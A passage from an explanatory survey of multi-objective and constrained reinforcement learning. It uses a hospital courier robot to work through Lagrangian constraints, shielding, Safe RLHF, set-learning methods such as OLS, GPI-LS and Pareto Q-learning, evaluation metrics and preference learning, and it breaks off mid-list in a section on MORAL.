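The slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $V_{\text{caution}} - 4$. Since the multiplier has to make $L$ small, the algorithm moves it in the opposite direction, with a step size $\eta$:

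$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0, \; \lambda + \eta\left(4 - V_{\text{caution}}\right)\right)$$

The penalty grows when the robot is less cautious than required and shrinks when it is more cautious than required. With a step size of 0.1, each round of playing fast raises the multiplier by 0.4, and each round of playing careful lowers it by 0.6. These changes balance out when the robot plays fast in 60% of rounds, which is the best mixture. But this mixture is only an average over training. If the engineer stops training and keeps the latest policy, the robot may always play fast or always play careful. A neural network that chooses actions at random can settle on something in between, though training may still swing back and forth.

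If the hospital rules out random mixtures, the method has a deeper problem. The best allowed policy is then middle, with 4 parcels, but the multiplier still moves towards 1, where the Lagrangian equals 6.

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, use this method to limit unethical acts in a survival game. After each policy update, they compare the average number of violations in recent episodes with the limit and adjust the multiplier. They note that the method still maximises a linear combination of average results.

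Skalse and colleagues use multipliers to enforce a ranking. Their policy-gradient method first improves the top objective, then improves the second while requiring the first to stay within a small tolerance of the level it has reached. Training determines this limit, so the designer doesn't have to choose it. In practice, the method updates all the objectives together, with slower learning steps for the lower ones.

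Skalse and colleagues compared their ranking methods with three constrained methods on three tasks, and the results varied widely. In a grid with unsafe squares, one ranking method was the safest but earned no reward. Two others were about as safe as most of the constrained methods and earned the most reward. At a busy road junction, every method had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random, but still learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues say that their methods "fail gracefully" in such cases, because they still improve the second objective. This seems a poor outcome for a car that is supposed to put safety first, since its designers would probably rather it didn't enter the junction if it can't learn to avoid collisions.

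### On average, in every episode or during training

A limit on the average works like SER, because a good shift can make up for a bad one. If the hospital requires at least 4 caution points on every shift, the mixture of fast and careful is no longer acceptable, and middle is the best policy. Singh and colleagues argue that ethical violations should be judged in each episode, because an agent with few violations on average may still commit many of them in a few episodes.

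Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues introduced in 2022, enforces a limit within each episode by adding the remaining cost budget to the state. The courier would start each shift with a budget of 6 missed caution points and lose one every time it failed to slow down. If it missed more than 6, a large penalty would replace its ordinary reward. The robot can therefore learn to hurry while it has budget left and slow down when it doesn't. Singh and colleagues describe the aim as keeping to a hard cap "almost surely", meaning with probability one, though a trained network may still fall short of this. The robot also has to keep measuring its costs after training, like any agent whose state includes past rewards.

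An agent might break either kind of limit while it is learning. A courier trained in a simulator can do so thousands of times without hurting anyone, but one trained in a real hospital can't. Skalse and colleagues state that their methods lead to a safe final policy but don't guarantee safety during training.

At each update, constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, looks for a policy close to the current one that should earn more reward without exceeding the cost limit. Keeping the change small makes its predictions of reward and cost more reliable, because the data come from the current policy. According to Qiu and colleagues, the method depends on accurate cost estimates and requires a lot of computation. A later version takes a step to increase the reward, then projects the result back onto the set of policies that meet the limit. Both versions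 limit expected costs, so a policy that meets the limit can still have individual episodes with high costs.

In shielding, a separate program called the shield checks each action the agent is about to take and blocks any it classes as unsafe. A shield for the courier might prevent it from passing within a metre of a patient at full speed. The shield can do this from the start of training, whatever the agent has learned. But its designers need to know in advance when an action is dangerous, and the shield has to detect those situations correctly. To enforce a rule about totals, such as at least 4 caution points per shift, the shield would also have to keep count and block actions early enough that the robot could still reach 4.

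Singh and colleagues object that shielding makes safety depend on the shield rather than on what the agent has learned. The courier might learn to rush at every crossing and rely on the shield to slow it down, which would make it dangerous if the shield were removed. This is a good reason to test the agent without its shield in a simulator, but a weaker reason not to use a shield, since it protects patients whether or not the agent has learned to act safely.

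### Helpfulness and harm in language models

Developers of chatbots face a similar conflict, because the most helpful answer to a request may be harmful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In 2023 a group at Peking University introduced a constrained version called Safe RLHF. The researchers asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and used these judgements to train a reward model that predicts how helpful an answer is and a cost model that predicts how harmful it is. They then trained the language model to increase the reward, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the average cost under a limit.

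Because Safe RLHF's limit applies to an average over many requests, it has the same weakness as the courier's mixture. Extremely cautious answers to some requests can offset harmful answers to others. A later method, Rectified Policy Optimization, addresses this by applying the limit to each request separately. In 2025, Safe RLHF-V extended the original approach to models that also process images. It also uses separate reward and cost models and a multiplier.

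Rankings are harder to build into a single training score. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to propose scientific ideas, and scores each idea on a checklist of five primary items, including feasibility and sound method, and four secondary items. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items it meets. This formula doesn't produce the strict hierarchy the paper describes, because an idea that meets all five primary items gets 5, while one that meets only three of them and all four secondary items gets 7.

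### Do constrained methods belong to the same family?

Roijers and colleagues distinguish constrained objectives from regular ones because the constrained ones have explicit priority. However, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups constrained learning with lexicographic ordering among the single-policy methods, and Qiu and colleagues call safe reinforcement learning a special case of multi-objective learning if the safety cost counts as another objective.

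There is a mathematical case for a single family. The courier's limit is equivalent to a utility function that equals the number of parcels when the average caution total is at least 4, and minus infinity when it is lower. More parcels or more caution never lowers this utility. In the taxonomy of Roijers and colleagues, the problem would then belong with those that have a known, monotonically increasing utility function and a user who needs one policy and accepts one that involves chance. The mixture of fast and careful is the kind of solution the taxonomy gives for such problems.

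Constraints belong to this family, but they aren't interchangeable with the other methods. The utility function for a constraint treats an average of 3.9 caution points as no better than 0, so it gives the agent no guidance when no policy can meet the limit. A thresholded ordering still prefers 3.9. Qiu and colleagues describe constrained learning as choosing a Pareto-optimal policy that meets the constraints, but a limit alone doesn't ensure Pareto optimality, so the agent can miss improvements in one objective that wouldn't worsen another. For example, if the courier had another policy with 4 parcels and 7 caution points, it would dominate middle, but a method that maximises parcels with a lower limit of 4 caution points on every shift could return either one.

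## How do methods learn a whole set of policies?

To use a priority or a limit, the hospital has to state it before training, and it gets only one courier policy. If it wants to compare several policies before choosing one, training has to produce a set. Outer-loop methods build this set by solving single-objective problems, usually one for each choice of weights. Inner-loop methods change the learning algorithm so that one run learns many policies.

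### One weighting after another

The simplest outer-loop method trains a policy for each weighting on a fixed list and discards the dominated ones. It works with any single-objective algorithm, and the training runs can be done in parallel. But a fixed list wastes effort. A sweep over 20 weights trains the courier 20 times and finds only two policies, the fast one with 10 parcels and 0 caution points, and the careful one with 0 parcels and 10 caution points. A sweep can also miss policies. A courier policy with totals of (6, 6) would be best only for weights on parcels between 0.4 and 0.6, so a sweep over 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 would skip it, and the results would not show that a policy was missing.

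Optimistic Linear Support (OLS) uses the results so far to choose the next weight. Researchers devised it for planning, and Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined it with neural networks. For a courier that has the (6, 6) policy, it works as follows:

1. Train at the two extreme weights, 1 and 0 on parcels. This yields the fast and careful policies.
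2. Find the corner weights, where the best policy found so far changes. The only one is 0.5, where fast and careful both score 5.
3. Calculate how much a new policy could improve on that score. The first two runs showed that no policy exceeds 10 on either objective, so a new policy could score at most 10, an improvement of 5.
4. Train at the corner weight with the largest possible improvement. At 0.5, this yields the (6, 6) policy, which scores 6.
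5. Update the corner weights, which are now 0.4 and 0.6. The last run showed that no policy's two totals add up to more than 12. At a weight of 0.6, the best conceivable policy therefore has totals of (10, 2) and scores 6.8, only 0.8 more than the current best.
6. Repeat until no corner weight offers an improvement above a chosen threshold.

With a threshold of zero, OLS trains at 0.4 and 0.6, finds nothing better and stops after five runs. With a threshold of 1, it stops after three runs.

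A method only needs to check the corner weights. Between two neighbouring corners, the score of the best known policy changes linearly with the weight. The best achievable score is the maximum of many such lines, so it can only bend upwards. The gap between the two scores is therefore largest at one of the corners.

This reasoning holds only if each run finds the best policy for its weights, which deep reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee. Mossalam and colleagues therefore used the possible improvement only as a rule of thumb. They also changed the network to estimate each action's value separately for every objective, because OLS requires a policy's whole value vector.

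Similar weights often have similar best policies, so a new run can start from the network trained at the nearest earlier weight. Mossalam and colleagues tested this on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard benchmark in which a submarine searches a grid for ten treasures. The more distant treasures are worth more but take longer to reach. Training from scratch gave the largest errors. Copying the whole network sometimes backfired when the copied policy was already the best one for the new weight. Copying everything except the last layer, which restarted from random values, worked best. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses the same outer loop to produce a set of policies for running an electricity grid.

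### Combining policies already found

Generalised policy improvement (GPI) uses the stored policies to build a new one without further training:

$$\pi^{\text{GPI}}(s;\mathbf{w}) \in \arg\max_a \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $\mathbf{Q}^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the vector of expected totals if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows the stored policy $\pi$. For each action, the agent finds the highest weighted total it could expect by following any one stored policy afterwards, and it takes the action for which this total is highest. If, for the current weights, one stored policy handles the wards better and another handles the loading bay better, the courier can use each where it works best. If the stored estimates are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy.

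*Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) uses GPI to choose the next weight. Its method, GPI-LS, trains at the corner weight where the combined policy beats the best stored policy by the largest margin. The agent can already achieve this improvement, whereas the improvement OLS uses to rank weights might not be achievable.

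The difference matters when training time is short. Alegre and colleagues compared GPI-LS with SFOLS in Deep Sea Treasure, allowing only 4,000 learning steps per weight. SFOLS, a method from *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022), chooses weights as OLS does. It kept adding policies that were not the best for their weights, which made its later choices of weights worse. GPI-LS soon had a nearly optimal policy for every weighting.

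GPI-LS finds a convex coverage set after finitely many runs if each run finds an optimal policy. If each run comes within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, so does the final set. Alegre and colleagues also bound the loss before training is complete. For weights $\mathbf{w}$, the combined policy falls short of the optimum by at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(r_{\max} \min_i \lVert \mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}_i \rVert + \delta\right)$$

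where $\mathbf{w}_i$ are the weights trained so far, $r_{\max}$ is the length of the largest reward vector and $\delta$ is the error of each trained policy at its own weights. With a discount factor of 0.99, no training error and the nearest trained weights 0.1 away, the bound is $20\,r_{\max}$. The largest conceivable total is $100\,r_{\max}$, so the bound still allows a considerable loss.

### Learning the policies together

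Leon Barrett and Srini Narayanan introduced the best-known inner-loop method, convex hull value iteration, in 2008. Ordinary value iteration applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle. The multi-objective version stores a set of value vectors instead of a single number:

$$\mathcal{Q}(s,a) = \mathbf{R}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \; \text{hull}\left(\bigcup_{a'} \mathcal{Q}(s',a')\right)$$

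The hull operation keeps only the vectors that are best for some choice of weights. Adding a vector to a set means adding it to every member, and adding two sets means forming every pairwise sum. Once the sets have converged, the user can pick any weights and find the best policy for them. Strictly speaking, this is a planning method, because it requires the transition probabilities $T$ and expected rewards $\mathbf{R}$ in advance. The sets can grow quickly. If an action can lead to three different states with ten vectors each, the method must calculate 1,000 combinations before any pruning.

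Pareto Q-learning, which Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014) introduced in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, learns from experience instead. It discards only dominated vectors, so it can keep policies that no weighted sum would select. Ordinary Q-learning moves an old estimate a little towards a new one. With sets, it is unclear which old vector should move towards which new one, especially if the sets differ in size. Pareto Q-learning avoids this problem by storing the average immediate reward $\bar{\mathbf{r}}(s,a)$ separately from the set of future totals. If each action always leads to the same next state $s'$, the update is

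$$\mathcal{N}(s,a) \leftarrow \text{ND}\left(\bigcup_{a'} \mathcal{Q}(s',a')\right), \qquad \mathcal{Q}(s,a) = \bar{\mathbf{r}}(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathcal{N}(s,a)$$

where ND removes dominated vectors. Suppose the courier's first move earns (1, 0) and leads to a junction, from which it can still earn (9, 0), (3, 4) or (2, 3). The update drops (2, 3), because (3, 4) dominates it, and adds (1, 0) to the other two. The first move therefore has the set {(10, 0), (4, 4)}, which represents the fast and middle policies. If another first move leads to (0, 10), convex hull value iteration would discard (4, 4) at the starting point, but Pareto Q-learning keeps it.

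To follow the middle policy, the robot has to remember its target, (4, 4). After the first move, it subtracts the reward of (1, 0) from the target. At the junction, it then looks for an action whose set contains the remainder, (3, 4).

Felten and colleagues explain that methods of this type still rely on tables because a neural network would have to output sets of different sizes for different states and actions, which remains hard. Even with correct sets, the agent has no obvious way to choose actions during training, because there may be no action that dominates the others. These methods can also miss policies in small tasks. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026) ran Pareto Q-learning on a task in which an agent descends a tree to pick fruit. Pareto Q-learning found 34 trade-offs on average, while their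 own method found 64.

### One network for every weighting

A preference-conditioned network takes the user's weights for the objectives as an input, so the user can change them without retraining the network. However, training on new weights can overwrite what the network learned for old ones. In 2019 Axel Abels and colleagues countered this by training on each experience twice, once with the current weights and once with weights from earlier in training. They also kept the store of past experience varied, so that it would not contain only recent behaviour.

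The Envelope method, which Runzhe Yang, Xingyuan Sun and Karthik Narasimhan introduced the same year, shares discoveries between weightings. It stores a vector estimate $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$ and updates it as follows:

$$\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w}) \leftarrow \mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w}) + \alpha\left(\mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*,\mathbf{w}^*) - \mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})\right)$$

$$(a^*,\mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a',\,\mathbf{w}'} \; \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(s',a',\mathbf{w}')$$

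An ordinary update searches only over the next action $a'$, using the estimates for $\mathbf{w}$. Envelope also searches over other weights $\mathbf{w}'$, but still scores every result with $\mathbf{w}$. Suppose the courier has discovered a shortcut while training with a weight of 0.9 on parcels. The update for a weight of 0.6 can use that shortcut immediately if it also scores well at 0.6. GPI applies the same idea when the agent chooses an action rather than when it learns.

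Another conditioned method, CAPQL, gives the agent a bonus for randomness. This helps where a weighted sum would make the policy change abruptly as the weight changes. Suppose the courier picks one of its three usual policies at the start of each shift, with a weight of 0.55 on parcels. Fast scores 5.5, careful 4.5 and middle 4, so without the bonus the courier always picks fast. With a bonus equal to the entropy of its choice, a standard measure of randomness, it picks fast on about 63% of shifts, careful on 23% and middle on 14%. These percentages change smoothly with the weight, so the user can reach trade-offs between the extremes. However, the courier sometimes picks middle, although a mixture of only fast and careful would be better.

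### Populations of policies

Evolutionary algorithms work on a population of solutions, which suits a search for many trade-offs. Prediction-guided multi-objective reinforcement learning (PGMORL), from 2020, applies this idea to neural network policies. It trains each policy with PPO on a weighted sum of the objectives, then uses the results to fit a model that predicts how much a policy would improve if trained further with given weights. It chooses the pairs of policies and weights that should extend the Pareto front the most, trains each policy with its paired weights, and keeps copies of the best policies found.

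PGMORL, GPI-LS and the conditioned networks seem to have little in common, but all of them break the problem into single-objective ones. Felten and colleagues borrow a list of building blocks from multi-objective optimisation and reinforcement learning to describe such methods:

- **Scalarisation:** a weighted sum, the Chebyshev function or another utility function.
- **Weights:** whether they are fixed or change during training, and how the method generates them.
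- **Reference points:** the ideal results that functions such as Chebyshev need.
- **Cooperation:** what the policies share, such as network layers, starting parameters, experience or a model of the environment.
- **Selection:** which policy and weights to train next.
- **Archive:** whether the method saves the best policies, so that later training cannot lose them.
- **Buffer:** which past experience to keep and reuse.
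- **Sampling:** how the agent gathers new experience.

The taxonomy also covers the form of the network and the rule for improving it. It describes PGMORL and the 2019 conditioned network as follows:

| Building block | PGMORL | Conditioned network of Abels and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scalarisation | Weighted sum | Weighted sum |
| Weights | Evenly spread, generated at the start | Drawn at random from time to time |
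| Reference points | Not needed | Not needed |
| Cooperation | None | All policies share one network |
| Selection | Largest predicted improvement | Random weights |
| Archive | Best policies so far | None |
| Buffer | Recent experience, separate for each policy | Varied experience, shared |
| Sampling | Follows the selected policy | Follows the policy for the current weights |

The table helps to explain why PGMORL needs so much data. PGMORL trains its policies with PPO, which learns only from experience gathered by the current policy, so the policies can't learn from each other's experience.

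Designers can also replace one block and keep the rest. Felten and colleagues tried this on a simulated running robot that trades speed against energy. Their basic version trained separate policies with fixed weights. They then let the policies share experience, and adjusted the weights to push neighbouring policies apart. If a policy does at least as well as its nearest neighbour on an objective, its weight on that objective is multiplied by 1.05, and otherwise it is divided by 1.05. Over ten runs, the version with both changes generally had the largest hypervolume, but no version stood out on expected utility. The combined version performed about as well as PGMORL and CAPQL, or better. This counts against the common belief that a single conditioned network learns more efficiently than separate ones.

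Most of the methods Felten and colleagues surveyed use weighted sums, but decomposition doesn't require them. In a doctoral thesis, Ropke (2026) uses decomposition to extend single-objective methods to the Pareto front.

### What the scores hide

To compare sets of policies, researchers usually reduce each set to a single number, most often the hypervolume:

$$\text{HV}(F;\mathbf{z}) = \text{volume}\left(\bigcup_{\mathbf{V} \in F} \{\mathbf{x} : \mathbf{z} \leq \mathbf{x} \leq \mathbf{V}\}\right)$$

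Here $F$ is the set of value vectors and $\mathbf{z}$ is a reference point that should be worse than all of them. A set that completely dominates another has the larger hypervolume, whatever the user's utility function. But the reference point affects how much each policy seems to matter. In the courier example, adding the middle policy to the fast and careful policies always increases the hypervolume by 16. With a reference point of (0, 0), that is the whole hypervolume, because the fast and careful policies each score zero on one objective. With (−10, −10), it is 16 out of a total of 316.

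Felten and colleagues tested two methods on a version of Deep Sea Treasure where most of the treasures, like the courier's middle policy, lie below the line between the two extremes. The method based on weighted sums found only the two extremes, while the one based on the Chebyshev function found several treasures in between but sometimes missed one end of the front. The weighted-sum method still had the larger hypervolume, because the two extremes accounted for so much of it. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* adds that a varied set of poor policies can also have a high hypervolume.

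Expected utility averages over the users who might choose from the set:

$$\text{EU}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\left[\max_{\mathbf{V} \in F} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}\right]$$

If all weights are equally likely, the fast and careful policies together have an expected utility of 7.5, and the fast policy alone has 5. Expected utility is easier to interpret than a volume, but it depends on what we assume about users. Adding the middle policy leaves the score at 7.5, even though a user who wants some of both would choose it.

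The formula also assumes that every user gets the best policy in the set, which a conditioned network doesn't guarantee. Suppose a faulty courier robot uses the careful policy when the weight on parcels is above 0.5 and the fast policy when it is below. It has the same two policies as a working robot, so its hypervolume and the expected utility given by the formula are the same. But its users actually get an average utility of 2.5 instead of 7.5.

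### Does the agent follow the weights?

De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They define controllability as the degree to which changes in the weights produce the intended changes in behaviour. They measure it for each objective with Spearman's rank correlation between the weight on that objective and the reward the agent earns for it. A score of 1 means that more weight always brings more reward, and a score of −1 means that it always brings less.

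They trained one agent conditioned on the weights and two that ignore them on Tetris, Snake and a team battle game, each with three objectives. They trained each agent 30 times on each game, from different random starting points, and selected the best run for each combination. They then tested the conditioned agent with 30 evenly spaced weightings.

The usual scores didn't reliably identify the agent that users could control. In the battle game, an agent trained with ordinary PPO had a hypervolume of 1.33, compared with 0.37 for the conditioned agent, and also had the higher expected utility. It simply played better. The correlations told users more about the conditioned agent:

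| Game | Correlation for each of the three objectives |
|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |
| Battle game | 0.52, 0.74, 0.06 |
| Snake | −0.16, −0.66, 0.96 |

In Snake, raising the weight on one objective tended to lower the reward the agent earned for it, possibly because the reward was badly designed. In Tetris, the researchers switched all the weight to rotating pieces halfway through a game, and the agent soon rotated them much more often.

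The correlation can fall below 1 even when the agent obeys its user. A courier that always chose the best of its three policies would change its behaviour only once, at a weight of 0.5, so its correlation over 30 evenly spaced weights would be about 0.87. A strongly negative correlation is still a clear warning. A simpler check is to average the weighted reward that the agent earns when it receives each weighting. The faulty courier would score 2.5 on this check.

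### Three ways to learn more from the same data

Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use that average as one of their measures. They start from methods that prepare an agent for any reward function, including ones it never meets in training. Their network splits the value of an action into two parts:

$$Q(s,a,\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{F}(s,a,\mathbf{z}) \cdot \mathbf{z}, \qquad \mathbf{z} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{B}(s,a)\,R(s,a)\right]$$

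The function $\mathbf{B}$ turns a reward function $R$ into a short code $\mathbf{z}$, and $\mathbf{F}$ predicts what the agent can achieve by following the policy for that code. For each user, the agent calculates the code for that user's weighted reward.

The original version did badly on multi-objective tasks because it trained on codes that had little to do with the objectives. Chen and colleagues instead calculate codes from weighted rewards in small random batches of experience. These codes are relevant to the objectives but vary enough that the agent learns more than the user strictly needs.

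They compared their method with 11 others on robot simulations with up to five objectives, using 3 million steps and five runs per task. It had the best or nearly the best scores on every continuous control task. When the agents trained only on the extreme weightings and the equal one, the two strongest competitors got noticeably worse, while the new method lost little. A hopping robot trained with two objectives also performed well, without retraining, when the researchers added one or two more.

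*Momba* (Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues, 2026) keeps CAPQL's learning method almost unchanged but improves the network. It adds modern techniques that keep the network's inputs, internal signals and parameters on a steady scale. Its critic also predicts the probability of each possible weighted total instead of only the average. Over seven robot tasks with ten runs each, its hypervolume was about 132% higher than CAPQL's and about 35% higher than PGMORL's, even though PGMORL used between 12 and 120 times as many training steps. PGMORL still did better on one task, a swimming robot.

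The new network's size does not explain the gain, although it has about ten times as many parameters as CAPQL's. CAPQL improved when it was given the new critic, but not when its old network was enlarged. Some reported advantages of new multi-objective algorithms might therefore disappear if researchers gave the older ones better networks. The comparison with GPI-LS was less even. Štafa and colleagues ran that method for 200,000 steps instead of a million because 300,000 took more than five days.

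Zhang and colleagues train a few separate policies. After every batch, their algorithm finds the policy that would score highest on each recorded episode under the current weights, and only that policy learns from the episode. This prevents an episode that suits one trade-off from harming a policy meant for another. Three to five policies worked best on their robot tasks.

On the running robot, this routing reached a hypervolume of 5.17 million, compared with 5.00 million for GPI-LS and 3.17 million for assigning episodes at random. In a simple test with two goals, routing didn't help when the goals coincided, and it helped more the farther apart they were.

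The absolute numbers in these papers are hard to compare. On a running-robot task with the same two objectives, Zhang and colleagues report a hypervolume of 0.11 million for PGMORL, while Štafa and colleagues report 4.86 million. Differences in training time, reward definitions or reference points could explain the gap, but it shows how much a method's apparent quality depends on who runs it as a baseline.

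### Averaging language models

To avoid training a separate language model for every weighting, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed a method called rewarded soups in 2023. Starting from the same pre-trained model, they trained one copy for each reward, then averaged the copies' parameters:

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i$$

With two rewards, this takes two training runs, after which the user can choose any mixture in between. Averaging the parameters works here because the copies start from the same model and stay close to it. Averaging two unrelated networks usually produces one that doesn't work. In the experiments, the averaged models often came close to models trained directly on the weighted reward, but no theorem guarantees this, and the method may fail when training on different rewards moves the copies far apart.

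Later methods were designed to make the intermediate models more reliable or to avoid averaging. Conditional Language Policy (2024) trains the model on many reward weightings, including both mixtures and extremes. Rewards-in-Context (2024) puts the desired reward scores in the prompt, so it needs only one model. Bone Soup (2025) still averages models, but first trains each one on a mixture of rewards instead of a single reward, with the mixtures chosen to improve the averaged models' performance.

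Zhang and colleagues tested routing on two small language models, using a separate set of add-on parameters for each policy. With Qwen3-1.7B, the hypervolume rose from 0.51 for a single policy to 0.54 on one dataset, and from 0.46 to 0.48 on another. With Llama-3.2-1B, it rose from 0.34 to 0.35 and from 0.52 to 0.55, but assigning the training examples at random did about as well, giving 0.35 and 0.54. The benefit of routing was much smaller and less certain for language models than for the running robot.

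## How do methods learn and combine people's preferences?

Someone still has to supply the weights for a network that takes them as an input, and a hospital may not know whether to give its courier's parcels a weight of 0.4 or 0.6. Methods in this family infer the trade-off from people's answers or behaviour. Some also learn what the objectives are, and some have to account for disagreement between people.

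### Asking the user during training

Interactive methods let the user respond during training to what the agent has found it can achieve. Q-steering requires the user to name a target result, but many people would find it easier to say which of two results they prefer.

Interactive Thompson sampling, which Diederik Roijers, Luisa Zintgraf and Ann Nowé introduced in 2017, relies on such comparisons. It keeps one probability distribution over the user's weights and another over the average rewards of each action. In each round, the algorithm draws a guess at the weights and rewards from these distributions and takes the action that would be best if the guess were correct. It then draws a second guess, and the user is asked for a comparison only if the best action differs between the two. The user therefore gets fewer questions as the estimates improve. The method is for bandit problems, which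 have a single state and a list of actions. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues pointed out in *MORAL* (2022) that earlier interactive methods dealt mainly with such problems.

To learn from a comparison, a method needs a model of how people answer. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. If $\mathbf{r}(A)$ is the total reward vector of episode $A$, the probability that a user with weights $\mathbf{w}$ prefers $A$ to $B$ is

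$$P(A \succ B \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}(A))}{\exp(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}(A)) + \exp(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}(B))}$$

If two episodes are equally good under a weighting, each answer has a probability of 50%, and a wider gap between the episodes moves that probability closer to 0% or 100%. By Bayes' rule, each weighting's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the person's answer under that weighting.

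Suppose the hospital's weight on parcels is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and all three are equally likely at first. To keep the numbers small, count parcels and caution points in tens, so that the fast policy earns (1, 0) and the careful one (0, 1). The hospital compares them and prefers careful:

| Weight on parcels | Probability before | Chance of this answer | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
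| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The average weight falls from 0.5 to 0.44. With the original totals of 10 and 0, the same answer would have cut the probability that the weight is 0.8 to about 0.2%, so a single mistaken answer could almost eliminate the true weight. The scale of the rewards determines how much each answer changes the estimate.

The model also gives wrong results for users whose preferences aren't linear. Suppose a user consistently prefers the middle policy, with 4 parcels and 4 caution points, to both of the others. A weighted sum fits those answers best at a weight of 0.5, where the fast and careful policies tie and both score higher than the middle one. The robot would then choose one of the two policies the user rejected.

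A Gaussian process can avoid this mistake. It replaces the weighted sum with the looser assumption that similar results have similar utilities, and estimates the utility of each possible result with a margin of error. After enough comparisons, it can rank (4, 4) above both extremes. It usually needs more comparisons than a model with a few weights, because comparing one pair of results gives little information about very different ones.

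### Learning the objectives as well

The courier's two rewards come from a designer, who had to decide what counts as caution. Preference-based methods can also learn the reward vector. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) ask a teacher to compare two short stretches of behaviour under a stated weighting of the objectives. For example, the teacher might say which stretch of the courier's behaviour is better if parcels count for 70% and caution for 30%. A network is trained to predict a reward vector for each state and action, so that the Bradley–Terry probabilities match the teacher's answers. The Envelope method then uses these predicted rewards to train one policy network for all weightings.

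Mu and colleagues prove that a perfect teacher's answers are enough to find every policy on a convex Pareto front, and that putting all the weight on one objective at a time is enough for a front of any shape. For example, a teacher who looks only at parcels prefers the fast policy to the middle one, and a teacher who looks only at caution prefers the middle policy to the fast one, so neither policy dominates the other and the middle one stays. The second guarantee doesn't extend to the tested algorithm, Envelope, which maximises weighted sums and can still miss the middle policy.

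The proofs assume that the teacher can compare any two stretches of behavior under any weighting without ever giving contradictory answers, which few people could do. In the experiments, a program answered using the true rewards. Each round required 3,000 answers, covering 300 pairs under 10 weightings. On three standard benchmarks, the method mostly performed nearly as well as an agent trained directly on the true rewards. On an energy-storage task and a motorway-driving task, it had higher expected utility than that agent. The program's answers contained no information that the true rewards lacked, so this advantage must come from the learned rewards being easier to train on, or from chance over five runs. Mu and colleagues instead attribute it to the flexibility of preferences.

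*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns objectives and policies from several teachers with conflicting preferences, without demonstrations or a preset rule for combining those preferences. On simulated control and robot-arm tasks, it did better than methods that merge the teachers' preferences, and it still worked with noisy answers and fewer questions. Most of the teachers were programs. A small experiment with people showed that the approach is feasible, but it did not show how well the approach works for people who had no part in the research.

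A person who has to choose between speed and safety may refuse to pick either. Most preference-based methods discard such cases as noise. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat them as evidence that objectives conflict. A person can prefer $A$, prefer $B$, call them equal or call them incomparable. If $\delta_i$ is the advantage of $A$ over $B$ on objective $i$, and $d$ is the number of objectives, the four answers get these scores:

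$$h_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \quad h_B = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \quad h_{\text{equal}} = \alpha, \quad h_{\text{incomparable}} = \beta + \gamma\sqrt{d}\;\text{std}(\boldsymbol{\delta})$$

The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ describe how readily the person gives the last two answers. Counting in tens, fast beats careful by 1 on parcels and loses by 1 on caution, so the differences sum to 0 but have a standard deviation of 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.7$, the model predicts "incomparable" 46% of the time and each preference 17% of the time.

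Drago and colleagues then show that unlimited answers of this type would always reveal the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, the answers also determine each one, except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many reward vectors generally predict the same answers. Under this model, a designer therefore can't learn which component stands for safety from overall comparisons, however many people answer. The designer would need questions or data that separate the objectives.

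### MORAL: one reward for each demonstrator

Multi-objective reinforced active learning (MORAL) learns a separate objective from each person's demonstrations. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. In the adversarial version, an agent imitates the demonstrator while a second network, which supplies the reward function, learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's. Repeating this for $k$ demonstrators gives a vector of $k$ learned rewards, to which the designer can add a hand-written reward for the main task.

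The weights come next. MORAL starts with a uniform distribution over non-negative weights and repeats three steps:

1. Train the agent with PPO on the weighted sum of the rewards, using the average of the current distribution.
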